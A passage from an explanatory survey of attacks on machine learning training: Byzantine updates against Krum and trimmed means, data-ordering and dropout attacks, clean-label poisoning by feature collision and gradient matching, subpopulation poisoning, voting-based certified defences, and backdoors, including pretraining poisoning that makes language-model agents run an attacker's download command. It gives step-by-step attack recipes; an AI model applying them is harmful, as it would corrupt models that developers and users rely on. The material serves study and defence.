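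With ten participants and f = 2, each update's score counts its six nearest neighbours. The update of −10 scores 6 × 144 = 864 and the honest updates score 0, so the server uses an honest one. The update of −106 is too far away to affect any score but its own.

Krum tolerates f Byzantine participants out of n only if 2f + 2 < n, so a group of ten can include at most three. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a small change to Krum that raises the limit to any minority, which is four in a group of ten.

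The guarantee for Krum depends on how much the honest updates scatter. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest participants draw their data independently from the same source, so that their updates scatter around the true gradient g. If r is the typical distance between an honest update and g, the update that Krum selects points on average in roughly the right direction provided that

$$\eta(n, f)\, r < \lVert g \rVert$$

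For ten participants, their formula for η gives 4.8 with one Byzantine participant and 9.1 with three, so the gradient has to be several times as long as the scatter. Larger batches reduce the scatter, but the gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum, so the condition eventually fails. Blanchard and colleagues therefore prove only that the parameters reach a region where the loss is almost flat. Inside that region, attackers can use the scatter to bias the server's choice, and the region may not contain a good model.

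Krum also uses only one participant's update and discards the rest. Multi-Krum instead averages the m updates with the lowest scores. Practitioners tend to prefer it because it trains faster and resists attacks better in published comparisons.

### Hiding among the honest updates

Krum and similar rules rely on harmful updates being far from honest ones. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives a small example in which a server that uses the median still fails. Three honest gradients are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with an average of 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1, which has the wrong sign even though an honest participant sent it. This can happen because the honest gradients differ by more than the size of their average. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, if all the attackers send a small reversed copy of the honest average, Krum selects it.

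Baruch and colleagues built an attack on this weakness for an attacker who controls m of n participants. They designed it against the trimmed mean. For each parameter, this rule discards the values far from the median and averages the rest.

1. The corrupted participants compute honest updates on their own data. From these the attacker estimates the average μ and the standard deviation σ of the honest values for each parameter.
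2. The attacker works out how many honest participants must lie even further out than the corrupted ones for the median to fall on a corrupted value. This number is s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m.
3. Using the normal distribution, the attacker finds the largest distance z, in standard deviations, at which about s participants should lie further out.
4. Every corrupted participant sends μ + zσ for every parameter.

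With 24 corrupted participants out of 50, s is 2. Two out of 50 is 4%, and 4% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.75 standard deviations above the average, so z is 1.75. This slightly overstates how large z can be, because only 26 of the 50 participants are honest, and on average only one of them will be that far above the average. Baruch and colleagues used a z of at most 1.5 in their experiments.

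Such a shift can do harm because it may be larger in magnitude than the honest average and so reverse its sign. If the honest values for a parameter average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, a shift of 1.5 turns −0.5 into 1. The server then moves that parameter in the wrong direction, using a value that an honest participant could have sent. The attacker does the same to every other parameter in every round.

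Baruch and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 51 participants. A fifth of them were corrupted and shifted each parameter by one standard deviation. Without an attack, the network reached 59.6% accuracy. They report the drops in accuracy as percentages, which must be relative, since accuracy cannot fall by 66 points from 59.6%. The last column converts them.

| Aggregation rule | Reported drop | Approximate accuracy left |
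|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan (Krum followed by a trimmed mean) | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

Plain averaging did best because the honest majority dilutes the shift, whereas a server using Krum adopts a corrupted update in full. But one participant can still defeat averaging by sending a number like −28. An attacker who doesn't know which rule the server uses can have one participant attack the average and the others send the small shift.

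Against Krum, only one participant has to send the corrupted update, although the attacker needs a few more to estimate the average and the spread. With 5% of the 51 participants corrupted (two or three), accuracy under Krum fell by a third. The server will detect the poor accuracy, and Baruch and colleagues expect it to respond, for example by blocking groups of participants and checking whether training improves. They consider the attack less interesting than a backdoor for this reason, and because the attacker gains nothing from it later.

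### When honest participants have different data

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure how far attackers can mislead a given rule. They consider every possible set of updates x₁ to xₙ and every group S of n − f of them that could be the honest ones. Writing x̄ with the subscript S for the average of that group, they define the robustness coefficient of a rule F as

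$$\kappa^{*}(F) = \sup_{x_1, \dots, x_n,\; S} \; \frac{\lVert F(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^{2}}{\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^{2}}$$

The numerator is the squared distance between the rule's output and the average of the honest updates, and the denominator is the variance of those updates. A coefficient of 2 therefore means that the squared distance can be up to twice the variance.

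Bareilles and colleagues were the first to prove that Multi-Krum has a finite coefficient, nine years after its invention. They also slightly lowered the upper limit that *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) had proved for Krum. Their formulas give these ranges for ten participants.

| Rule | One Byzantine participant | Three Byzantine participants |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule at all | at least 0.13 | at least 0.75 |
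| Krum | 0.8 to 6.6 | 1.3 to 10.2 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging n − f updates | 0.5 to 2.6 | 3.0 to 7.8 |

No rule can reach zero error. Suppose nine participants send 0 and one sends 1. If the participant that sent 1 is Byzantine, the right answer is 0, and any sensible rule returns 0 because nine updates agree exactly. But if that participant is honest and one of the other nine is Byzantine, the honest average is 1/9, so 0 is wrong. Among ten banks, for example, one might send different updates because it lends to farmers while the rest lend to city workers, and the server can't tell from those updates alone whether that bank is an attacker.

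The coefficient multiplies the variance, so the possible error grows as the honest participants' data differ more. If all honest updates were identical, a robust rule would return exactly that update. When the data differ, training can still converge to a model near the best one for the honest participants, but the guaranteed quality worsens in proportion to the coefficient. Calculations that assume all participants' data come from the same source, like those of Blanchard and colleagues, are therefore too optimistic for most federated learning.

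Discarding unusual updates can also do harm when there is no attacker. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of content moderation, where honest users disagree about which words are abusive. A system that removes outliers may remove minorities' views.

### Can poisoned data do what false updates can?

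Someone who supplies only data can change the model only through the gradients that the data produce. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, while even a small network may have over a million parameters, so there are many updates that no single image can produce. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that in some systems, an attacker under this restriction can still steer training anywhere they could without it.

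They study personalised federated learning, in which each participant n has a local model θₙ and the server keeps a global model ρ that links them. Training minimises

$$\sum_{n} L_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \sum_{n} R(\rho, \theta_n)$$

where Dₙ is the participant's data and R is a penalty that grows with the distance between the local and the global model. According to their theorem, an attacker can steer the global model to a given target by sending false gradients if and only if some false dataset would bring it as close to that target as the attacker likes. The proof passes through an intermediate attack, in which the participant behaves as if it had a false local model. To get the system to learn that local model, the attacker submits enough examples labelled according to it. The theorem requires that

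- every participant's loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, which holds for linear and logistic regression but not for neural networks;
- the learning rate stays constant;
- a participant who supplies enough data consistent with some model gets a local model as close to it as desired, whatever the others supply;
- the false gradients themselves settle towards a fixed value.

Because of the last condition, the theorem covers an attacker who makes training settle on a bad model, but not one who makes the parameters diverge or keeps them moving forever. It also sets no limit on the size of the false dataset, although Farhadkhani and colleagues report that their own attack needed very little data. They also found a simple protection, which is to make the penalty grow with the distance between the models rather than with the square of that distance, so that no participant can send a gradient above a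 fixed length.

For neural networks, the evidence comes from experiments. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier turned malicious gradients into images in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024). At each training step, their attacker uses the model's current parameters and a set of images similar to the training data to compute the malicious gradient it would like to send. It then adjusts the pixels of a few poison images until their gradient resembles the malicious one, and adds the images to the batch. The method comes from privacy research, where attackers use it to reconstruct private training images from their gradients.

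Bouaziz and colleagues tried three malicious gradients. One reverses the average gradient, one turns it at a right angle so that training stalls, and one is the small shift from *A Little Is Enough*. They trained a network with 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10% accuracy, and ran each setting four times. The table shows the effect of the small shift when the attacker sends gradients directly and when it must send images. The optimisers are plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, which rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients. Poison percentages are measured against the whole batch, including the poison.

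| Optimiser and aggregation rule | False gradients | Poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, averaging | 10.2% accuracy at 1% poison | three of four runs diverged at 1% |
| SGD, Multi-Krum set to tolerate 10% | 41.7% at 1%, 15.0% at 5% | large loss of accuracy at 5% |
| Adam, averaging | 10.2% at 1% | 66.3% at 1%, 62.1% at 20%, against 67.1% without poison |

The images could do as much damage as the worst false gradients, but less reliably. At 1% poison, images that imitated the reversed or right-angled gradient slowed training slightly at most. With Multi-Krum and 5% poison, the server filtered out nearly all of those images but accepted 91% of the ones that imitated the small shift.

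The Adam optimizer protected the network against poisoned images but not against false gradients. The poisoned images still slowed training. The network reached its best accuracy in the fourth epoch (pass through the training data) without poison, but not until the 22nd with 20% poison. Adam doesn't protect every model. A small vision transformer trained with it failed completely when enough images imitated the reversed or right-angled gradient.

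The 1% figure comes from Bouaziz and colleagues, whose attacker knows the model's parameters at every step and makes new poison for each batch. Lu and colleagues fixed their poison before training began and did far less damage with 3%. Bouaziz and colleagues' attacker is more like a participant in federated learning than like someone who leaves bad images on the internet, and they call their attack a worst case. Requiring each poison image to stay close to a real one weakened the attack, and keeping the best version of the model from earlier in training also limited the damage.

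### Attacks on the order of the data

The order of genuine data can disturb training. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and two training batches with losses θ²/2 and (θ − 10)²/2, so the best compromise is θ = 5. Training starts there with a learning rate of 0.5. If the first batch comes first, θ moves to 2.5 and then to 6.25. In the opposite order, it moves to 7.5 and then to 3.75. With a learning rate of 0.01, the order hardly matters, as θ ends at 5.0005 or 4.9995. The effect of the order grows with the square of the learning rate.

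In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) used this effect against neural networks. Their attacker controls some component between the stored data and the training program, such as the disk software, and does not need to see the model. During the first epoch, the attacker does not change the order and trains a small stand-in model on the data passing through. The attacker then ranks the examples by the stand-in's loss and delivers them in a chosen order, such as from easy to hard. Training normally relies on random batches that resemble the whole dataset, and sorting the examples removes that resemblance.

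When the attacker moved examples between batches, a ResNet-18 that normally reached 90.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 did little better than guessing. Its highest accuracy, about 31%, came in the first epoch, before the attack began. Changing the order of whole batches lowered accuracy by 11 to 12 points. But the loss was only about one point or less when the attacker drew fresh batches in every epoch, which suggests that most of the damage came from repeating the same batches rather than from their order. On AG News, a collection of news articles, reordering whole batches had almost no effect, while moving articles between batches lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 34 points.

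A brief attack can also delay training for a long time. Shumailov and colleagues manipulated the order of the training data only in the tenth epoch and left it random otherwise. In the worst case, where each batch contained a single class, the network had not fully recovered 90 epochs later. An owner who pays for computing time would have to pay for the delay even if the final model were good.

An attacker who controls the order of the training data can also pursue narrower goals. By choosing genuine images whose combined gradient resembled that of images with a trigger, the attacker planted a backdoor without showing the network the trigger during training. In the most successful setting, where the attacker could see the model, 91% of test images with the trigger got the attacker's label. Accuracy on ordinary images was 78.5%, against 79.6% without the attack, so training converged normally.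 Another trigger, made of nine white lines, worked on at most 34% of images.

### Attacks on the randomness of training

Dropout normally switches off randomly chosen units of a network. *Dropout Attacks* (2023) describes an attacker who chooses the units instead. The attack runs on the training server, but the server's operator need not be dishonest, because a corrupted copy of the dropout code is enough. Its four variants are minimum activation, sample dropping, neuron separation and blind neuron separation.

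The harm depends on how the code picks which units to switch off. If it always switches off the units that respond most strongly, the network learns less from every example, which harms training as a whole. If it does so only for examples of one class, training can converge while the model remains poor at that class, as in the attack that the NIST taxonomy cites. An owner who checks only whether the loss has settled would miss this. To detect it, they would have to compare the model's accuracy on each class.

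Inspecting the training data doesn't reveal either attack, because every example is genuine. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. This is harder for dropout. According to *Dropout Attacks*, a full record would have to list every unit switched off at every step, which would take too many resources.

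## How can poison make one chosen input or one group of inputs fail?

A single poisoned image can make a chosen, unaltered input fail if the victim retrains only the last layer of a pretrained network. Published attacks on networks trained from scratch use several hundred poisoned images. To make a whole group of inputs fail, the attacker needs roughly as many poisoned examples as the group has genuine ones.

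### With and without control of the labels

An attacker who controls labels can add the target to the training data with the wrong label. A network flexible enough to fit every training example will learn that label and predict it for the target later. An attacker who cannot add records may still be able to change labels. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) studies an attacker who flips labels in the existing data and knows what type of model the victim trains, but not the loss function or the training procedure.

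The clean-label case is harder. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a security system that classifies images of luggage. An attacker wants it to pass one particular suitcase as safe. People check every training image and label it correctly, but the attacker can alter a few images too faintly for them to notice. The system then does well on its validation data, so nobody sees a problem until the suitcase arrives.

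### Feature collision

An image classifier's earlier layers turn the pixels into a list of numbers called features, and its last layer uses those features to separate the classes. Developers with little data often download a trained network and retrain only its last layer. An attacker can download the same network and study its features.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used this to make images that look like one thing to a person and like another to the last layer. Let t be the target, say a picture of a plane, and let b be a base image from the class the attacker wants the plane to fall into, say a frog. If f(x) stands for the features of image x, the poison is

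$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \lVert f(x) - f(t) \rVert^{2} + \beta \, \lVert x - b \rVert^{2}$$

The first term gives the poison the features of the plane, the second keeps its pixels close to the frog, and β weights the two terms against each other. The attacker starts from the frog and alternates between a gradient step that lowers the first term and a step back towards the original picture. A person then labels the result a frog.

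Suppose an image has two pixels and the network computes a single feature, x₁ + 10x₂. The plane is (10, 0), with a feature of 10, and the frog is (0, 0), with a feature of 0. Changing the frog to (0, 1) barely alters the picture but raises its feature to 10. The last layer receives only the feature, so if training makes it label the changed frog as a frog, it must label the plane as a frog too.

Shafahi and colleagues attacked a network that retrained its last layer on 900 pictures of dogs and 900 of fish. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different target and one poison image, and it always worked. Accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of 0.2 points, from 99.5%. They warn against expecting a 100% success rate elsewhere, because the last layer had more weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801) and could therefore fit every example, including the poison.

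A single poison image failed when Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer of the network. In the two-pixel example, the network can stop using the second pixel, so that the feature becomes x₁. The poison then has a feature of 0, like other frogs, while the plane's feature stays at 10. Similarly, in a small network trained on CIFAR-10, the earlier layers changed until the poison's features were again close to those of other frogs. Shafahi and colleagues then blended a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into many different base images. Training on 50 of these images made the network label a chosen bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. They call retraining every layer "end-to-end training", but the network started from pretrained weights, so this was still a form of fine-tuning.

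The attacker also has to know which features the victim's network computes. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable against a known network, but different networks compute different features. A later variant, the bullseye polytope, surrounds the target's features with those of several poison images.

### Gradient matching

When a victim trains a model from scratch, its features change during training, so the attacker can't rely on a collision with fixed features. Geiping and colleagues instead imitate the effect of including the target in the training data with the wrong label. The mislabelled target's gradient would change the parameters a little at each step, so the attacker alters correctly labelled images until their combined gradient points in the same direction.

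Let x_t be the target and y_adv the label the attacker wants for it. The attacker may add a disturbance Δᵢ to each of P training images xᵢ, which keep their labels yᵢ, and minimises

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta) = 1 - \frac{\langle g_t,\, g_P \rangle}{\lVert g_t \rVert \, \lVert g_P \rVert} \qquad \text{where} \quad g_t = \nabla_{\theta} L(x_t, y_{\text{adv}}; \theta), \quad g_P = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_{\theta} L(x_i + \Delta_i, y_i; \theta)$$

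This is 0 when the two gradients point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed.

1. The attacker takes a clean, trained network and picks P training images from the class the target should fall into.
2. The attacker computes the target's gradient with the wrong label.
3. The attacker adjusts the P images to lower 𝓑, keeping every pixel within a distance ε of its original value.
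4. The attacker repeats step 3 for 250 steps from each of eight random starting points, and keeps the best set of images.

During step 3, the attacker also shifts, crops and flips the images at random, as the victim's training program will. This raised the attack's success rate from 32.5% to 91% against a victim who used such augmentation.

The attacker here uses one set of parameters to make the poison and then leaves it fixed, while Bouaziz and colleagues' attacker made new images at every training step. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the gradients stay aligned throughout training and the steps are small enough, each step of ordinary training also lowers the attacker's loss. The attacker ensures this alignment only for the network used to make the poison, but Geiping and colleagues found that it carried over when they trained a ResNet-18. The average alignment stayed positive throughout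 training on poisoned data, but turned negative on clean data.

The table compares four methods on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch. The attacker altered 1% of the training images (500 of 50,000) and knew the victim's architecture. MetaPoison, an earlier method, simulates a few steps of the victim's training each time it adjusts the poison.

| Method | Success on a small convolutional network (ε = 32 out of 255) | Success on ResNet-18 (ε = 16) |
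|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 52.5% | 1.25% |
| Bullseye polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| MetaPoison | 35% | 42.5% |
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90% |

Each figure comes from ten targets and eight newly trained networks per target, so differences of a few points mean little, but the collapse of feature collision on ResNet-18 is much too large to be due to chance.

On ImageNet, which has more than a million training images, altering 0.05% of them made a ResNet-18 misclassify the target 80% of the time. Making the poison took less than four hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 500 days for MetaPoison. The attack worked less well on a Google service that trains models without revealing their design, where the attacker's label ranked first in one run out of five but was in the top five every time. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, cites evidence that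 buying expired web domains would once have given an attacker control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images. That is about 40,000 images, though a smaller share than the 0.05% altered in ImageNet.

Filters that look for outliers did little better than guessing, because the poison images lie among the clean ones. Differentially private training, which limits each example's influence on the model and adds noise to the gradients, reduced the attack's success rate. But getting that rate below 15% lowered the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 points.

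### Easy and hard targets

Average success rates hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used gradient matching to try to move each of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of planes into each of the nine other classes. The attacker replaced 1% of the training set and knew the rest of it. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the 900 attacks worked in every trial and 17% worked in fewer than 40% of trials.

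Xu and colleagues can partly predict which targets will be hard to attack before running an attack. They train clean networks from many random starting points and count how often each network classifies the target correctly during training. For pictures that the networks nearly always got right, the attack's success rate fell as low as 47% for some wrong classes, compared with 94% for pictures they often got wrong. Shafahi and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2018, when their attack succeeded on 70% of the pictures of planes the network was least sure about and 53% of those chosen at random.

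An attacker who needs one particular suitcase to pass may therefore have much worse odds than average, while one who can choose among many suitcases has better odds. A defender can use the same measurements to decide which inputs to protect first.

### Attacks on a group

Making many inputs fail with the same poison is harder. Jagielski and colleagues used gradient matching to target 30 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images of one class at once, still with 500 poison images, and only 7% of the targets failed. When they targeted 30 similar images instead, 13% failed.

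"Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks" describes an attack on a whole group of inputs. The attacker does not know the victim's training data but has similar data, and chooses the group in one of two ways. FeatureMatch selects everyone with certain recorded features, such as an education level and an age band. ClusterMatch needs no such records. It runs the attacker's data through a neural network and uses the outputs of a late layer to group similar examples into, say, 100 clusters. Clusters are usually easier to attack than groups chosen by FeatureMatch, because the model can learn a separate rule for them without changing its other decisions.

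The attacker then adds members of the group with a wrong label, which requires control of the labels. Suppose the loan file contains 40 self-employed borrowers under thirty, of whom 36 repaid and four defaulted. A model that follows the majority in this group will approve its members until the attacker adds 33 forged defaults. If the file had 400 such borrowers in the same proportions, the attacker would need 321. Jagielski and colleagues therefore measure the poison relative to the size of the group, not the whole dataset, as does *Fragile Giants* (2024).

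The table gives results for ClusterMatch with one poisoned example per genuine member of the group. Damage is the rise in the error rate, in percentage points, averaged over the five groups with the largest rises.

| Data | Average group size | Damage inside the group | Damage outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, 25,000 for training | 181 | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| Photographs of faces, 7,000 for training | 38 | 38.5 | 2.9 |
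| Census records | 45 | 34.3 | 1.4 |
| Film reviews, 12,500 for training | 136 | 12.9 | 0.5 |

These are the most vulnerable groups, so an attacker who wants to target a particular group may do less damage. Knowing the victim's model also helps the attacker. On CIFAR-10, damage fell from 62 points to about 16 when the attacker used a different kind of network from the victim's to find the clusters. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) finds that when the classes are well separated, a group's vulnerability depends largely on properties such as its position relative to the rest of the data.

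### A writing task as the group

For a language model, the group can be all requests for one kind of task. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned 12 models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 ordinary examples and ten poisoned ones. Each poisoned example paired a request for creative writing, such as a poem on a given title, with a response that mentioned something the attacker chose, such as Guatemala or a particular year. The behaviour needs no special phrase to set it off, so this is not a backdoor.

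In its most vulnerable setting, each of 11 models put the attacker's content into more than 70% of its poems. The average rate across all models and settings was 39%. The content appeared in only 0.5% of answers to other tasks, and scores on three standard tests of ability changed by about one point. Mentioning the content five times in each poisoned example instead of once roughly doubled the success rate. The rate fell with output length, from 34% at 100 words to 12% at 1,000. Larger models were not consistently safer.

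The 1,000 ordinary examples came from other tasks, so the fine-tuning data contained no clean poems to counteract the ten poisoned examples. A developer whose data included many clean poems would probably be harder to attack. Sun and colleagues also found that training the models to predict the instructions as well as the answers made the attack much less successful.

### When no algorithm can tell poison from data

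Jagielski and colleagues prove that some learning algorithms cannot be defended against attacks on groups. The proof assumes that

- the data consist of k groups that do not overlap, and the learner knows which group each example belongs to;
- there are two possible labels;
- the learner gives each group a single label, chosen to minimise errors on that group's training examples and without regard to any other group.

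The attacker takes the smallest group and adds a copy of each member with the opposite label. In the loan example, this gives 40 repayments and 40 defaults. The learner cannot distinguish the genuine half from the forged one, so it can only guess. Strictly, the theorem needs one more forged record, which puts the chance of keeping the original answer below one half. The smallest of k groups has at most n/k of the n training examples, which limits the number of forged records needed. If one group makes up only 1% of the population, about 20 forged records in a dataset of 1,000 will suffice with a probability above 99%.

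The theorem covers only the smallest group and an attacker who controls labels. Real networks do not fully satisfy its assumptions, since no group's accuracy fell to zero even with two poisoned examples per genuine one. The theorem also does not rule out defences that use outside information, such as checking a separate set of examples from each group, though defenders would need to know which groups to include.

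Existing filters gave mixed results. One filter, TRIM, repeatedly trains a model and discards the examples with the highest loss. On the face data, it eliminated a 48-point rise in one group's error but increased the rise in another group from 24 points to 26. TRIM can increase the damage when poison outnumbers the genuine examples in a group, because the genuine examples then have the higher loss and TRIM discards them.

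### Splitting the data among models that vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits how much each training example can influence a prediction. The method divides the training data into k parts, trains a separate model on each part and has the models vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example's contents, so adding or removing one example doesn't move the others and changes only one part, one model and at most one vote.

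Suppose a bank trains 50 models this way, and on an accomplice's application 33 vote to refuse and 17 to approve. One forged record can turn at most one refusal into an approval, which narrows the gap by two votes. Eight forged records could make the vote 25 to 25, which still means refusal if the bank refuses in a tie, but a ninth could make it 24 to 26. The bank can guarantee this decision against eight added records without knowing anything about the attack. Changing an existing record counts as removing one and adding another, so the guarantee covers only four changed records.

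In general, if class c wins with n_c votes, the prediction survives any attack of up to

$$\bar{\rho} = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

additions and removals. The half-brackets mean rounding down. The term 𝟙[c′ < c] is 1 if the rival class has a lower number and 0 otherwise, because the lower-numbered class wins ties.

Using more models allows guarantees against larger attacks, but each model has less data to learn from. The table shows the attack size at which half of the test images are classified correctly and guaranteed to stay that way.

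| Data | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Additions or removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

Gradient matching alters 500 CIFAR-10 images. Each altered image counts as one removal and one addition, so a guarantee against nine such changes does not cover the attack's 1,000. The vote might still withstand the attack, but there is no proof that it will. The guarantee is also likely to be weak for members of small groups. If the loan file holds only a few similar borrowers, most of the 50 models will have been trained on none of them, and the vote may be close.

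The guarantees are much stronger against an attacker who can change only labels. Because the images are trustworthy, every model can learn features from all of them and use the labels in its own part of the training data to separate the classes. With 1,000 models, this version reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its guarantee covered up to 392 changed labels for half of the test images.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting also protects against backdoors, provided the trigger would not fool models trained without poisoned data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantees by using each training example in several of the voting models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poison any learner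 can tolerate. If that limit is right, voting comes within a constant factor of it when the models learn from as few examples as possible, so there may be little room for much larger gains.

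## How does a backdoor work, and how many poisoned examples does it need?

A few hundred poisoned examples can plant a simple backdoor, even in a training set of many billions of words, because ordinary data rarely contain the trigger and so do little to counteract the poisoned examples. More complicated behaviour seems to require more poisoned examples. Later training on clean data usually weakens a backdoor, but it did not remove the backdoor in several experiments.

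### Why the model still passes its tests

The attacker's loss for a hidden trigger has one part for ordinary inputs and one for inputs with the trigger. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) call the corresponding aims imperceptibility and effectiveness. Imperceptibility means that performance on ordinary inputs stays about where it would have been without the attack, and effectiveness means that the trigger works.

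The loan model shows why the two aims need not conflict. In the toy file of six past loans, a threshold of 35 thousand separates the defaults from the repayments. If an attacker adds forged repayments at incomes of 10, 20 and 30, they contradict the genuine defaults there, and no threshold gets all nine records right. Now suppose the forged records also have an odd phrase in the purpose field, which no genuine record contains, and the model can learn a bonus w for that phrase:

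$$\text{approve if} \quad \text{income} + w\,m > 35$$

Here m is 1 if the phrase is on the form and 0 if it isn't. Any w above 25 gets all nine records right. Without the phrase, w has no effect, so the bank's tests on ordinary applications give the same results as before.

The same model suggests why clean data don't dilute a backdoor much. A genuine record has m = 0, so its gradient with respect to w is zero. In one pass through the data, only the forged records move w, and they move it equally far however many genuine records the file holds, if the learning rate and batch size stay the same. A real network has no separate parameter for the trigger, so clean data can erode the backdoor, though only indirectly.

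### Stamped squares, blended patterns and hats

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered users who pay a cloud company to train a network for them, or who fine-tune one they have downloaded. The researchers built networks that had state-of-the-art accuracy on the user's training and validation samples but misbehaved on inputs the attacker chose. They started with a handwritten digit classifier and then built one for US street signs.

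An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, without running the training procedure. In an example Khaddaj and colleagues use to explain the method, the attacker adds a small red square to a small share of the training images and changes their labels to "dog". The trained network still recognises a horse correctly in an ordinary picture, but predicts "dog" if someone adds the red square.

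A trigger can be a pattern blended into the picture, as well as a patch. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, used random noise. With 115 poisoned examples, the attack success rate was above 97%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed close to the 97.83% of a model trained on clean data. The attacker can later blend the same noise into any picture to trigger the backdoor, whereas Shafahi and colleagues made their poison by blending in a faint copy of one chosen target.

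A clean-label backdoor avoids mislabelled examples, such as a horse labelled as a dog, which someone checking the training set may notice. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels alone. The classifier they trained became more likely to classify any picture as a cat when a hat was added.

A backdoor is harder to plant when the attacker must keep the labels correct. Suppose a broker writes the odd phrase on the forms of clients who earn 40, 50 and 60 thousand and will repay. The threshold of 35 already classifies them correctly, so training can leave w at 0. The broker needs clients whom the model would otherwise get wrong, such as people who repay on an income of 30. To classify them correctly, the model needs a w above 5, which is enough to approve an applicant on 31 but may not be enough for one on 20.

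### Who has to supply the trigger

In most of these attacks, the attacker or an accomplice adds the trigger to the input. But a trigger can also be something that occurs in ordinary inputs, in which case it is often called a semantic trigger. Researchers have used sentence structure, writing style and mentions of events after the model's release as triggers of this kind. A user then sets off the backdoor unknowingly, so the attacker doesn't need the control over test inputs that Vassilev and colleagues attribute to backdoor attacks.

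This means the attacker can no longer choose when the backdoor activates, and the owner's tests may activate it. Clean training data may also contain the trigger. If a few honest borrowers had written the trigger phrase and defaulted, training on their records would lower w.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared a rare trigger with an ordinary one. The attacks targeted agents, language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a user's computer. The attacker wanted the agent to run a command that downloads and executes a script from the attacker's server. Because the attacker can rewrite the script at any time, this one fixed command gives them lasting control over the machine.

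The rare trigger was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, and the company's own staff might type such a path in a normal request. Hu and colleagues trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents. The table gives attack success rates for the finished agents.

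| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

An attack counts as successful if at least one of 32 attempts at the same request produces the command. This measure is generous, since an 8% chance per attempt gives a 93% chance of at least one success, though a real attacker may well get that many attempts. The comparison between triggers is also uneven, because the file path was part of the user's request, while the rare string appeared in a scrap of text attached to an unrelated task.

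The ordinary trigger worked just as well with paths that had never appeared in the poisoned examples, so the models had learned the general pattern. Without a trigger, they produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

### 250 documents at every size

Earlier work on poisoning language model pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, which few attackers could get into the data. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

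They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and the two smaller sizes were also trained in separate runs on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions into the training text for each of these eight combinations, and ran every setting three times.

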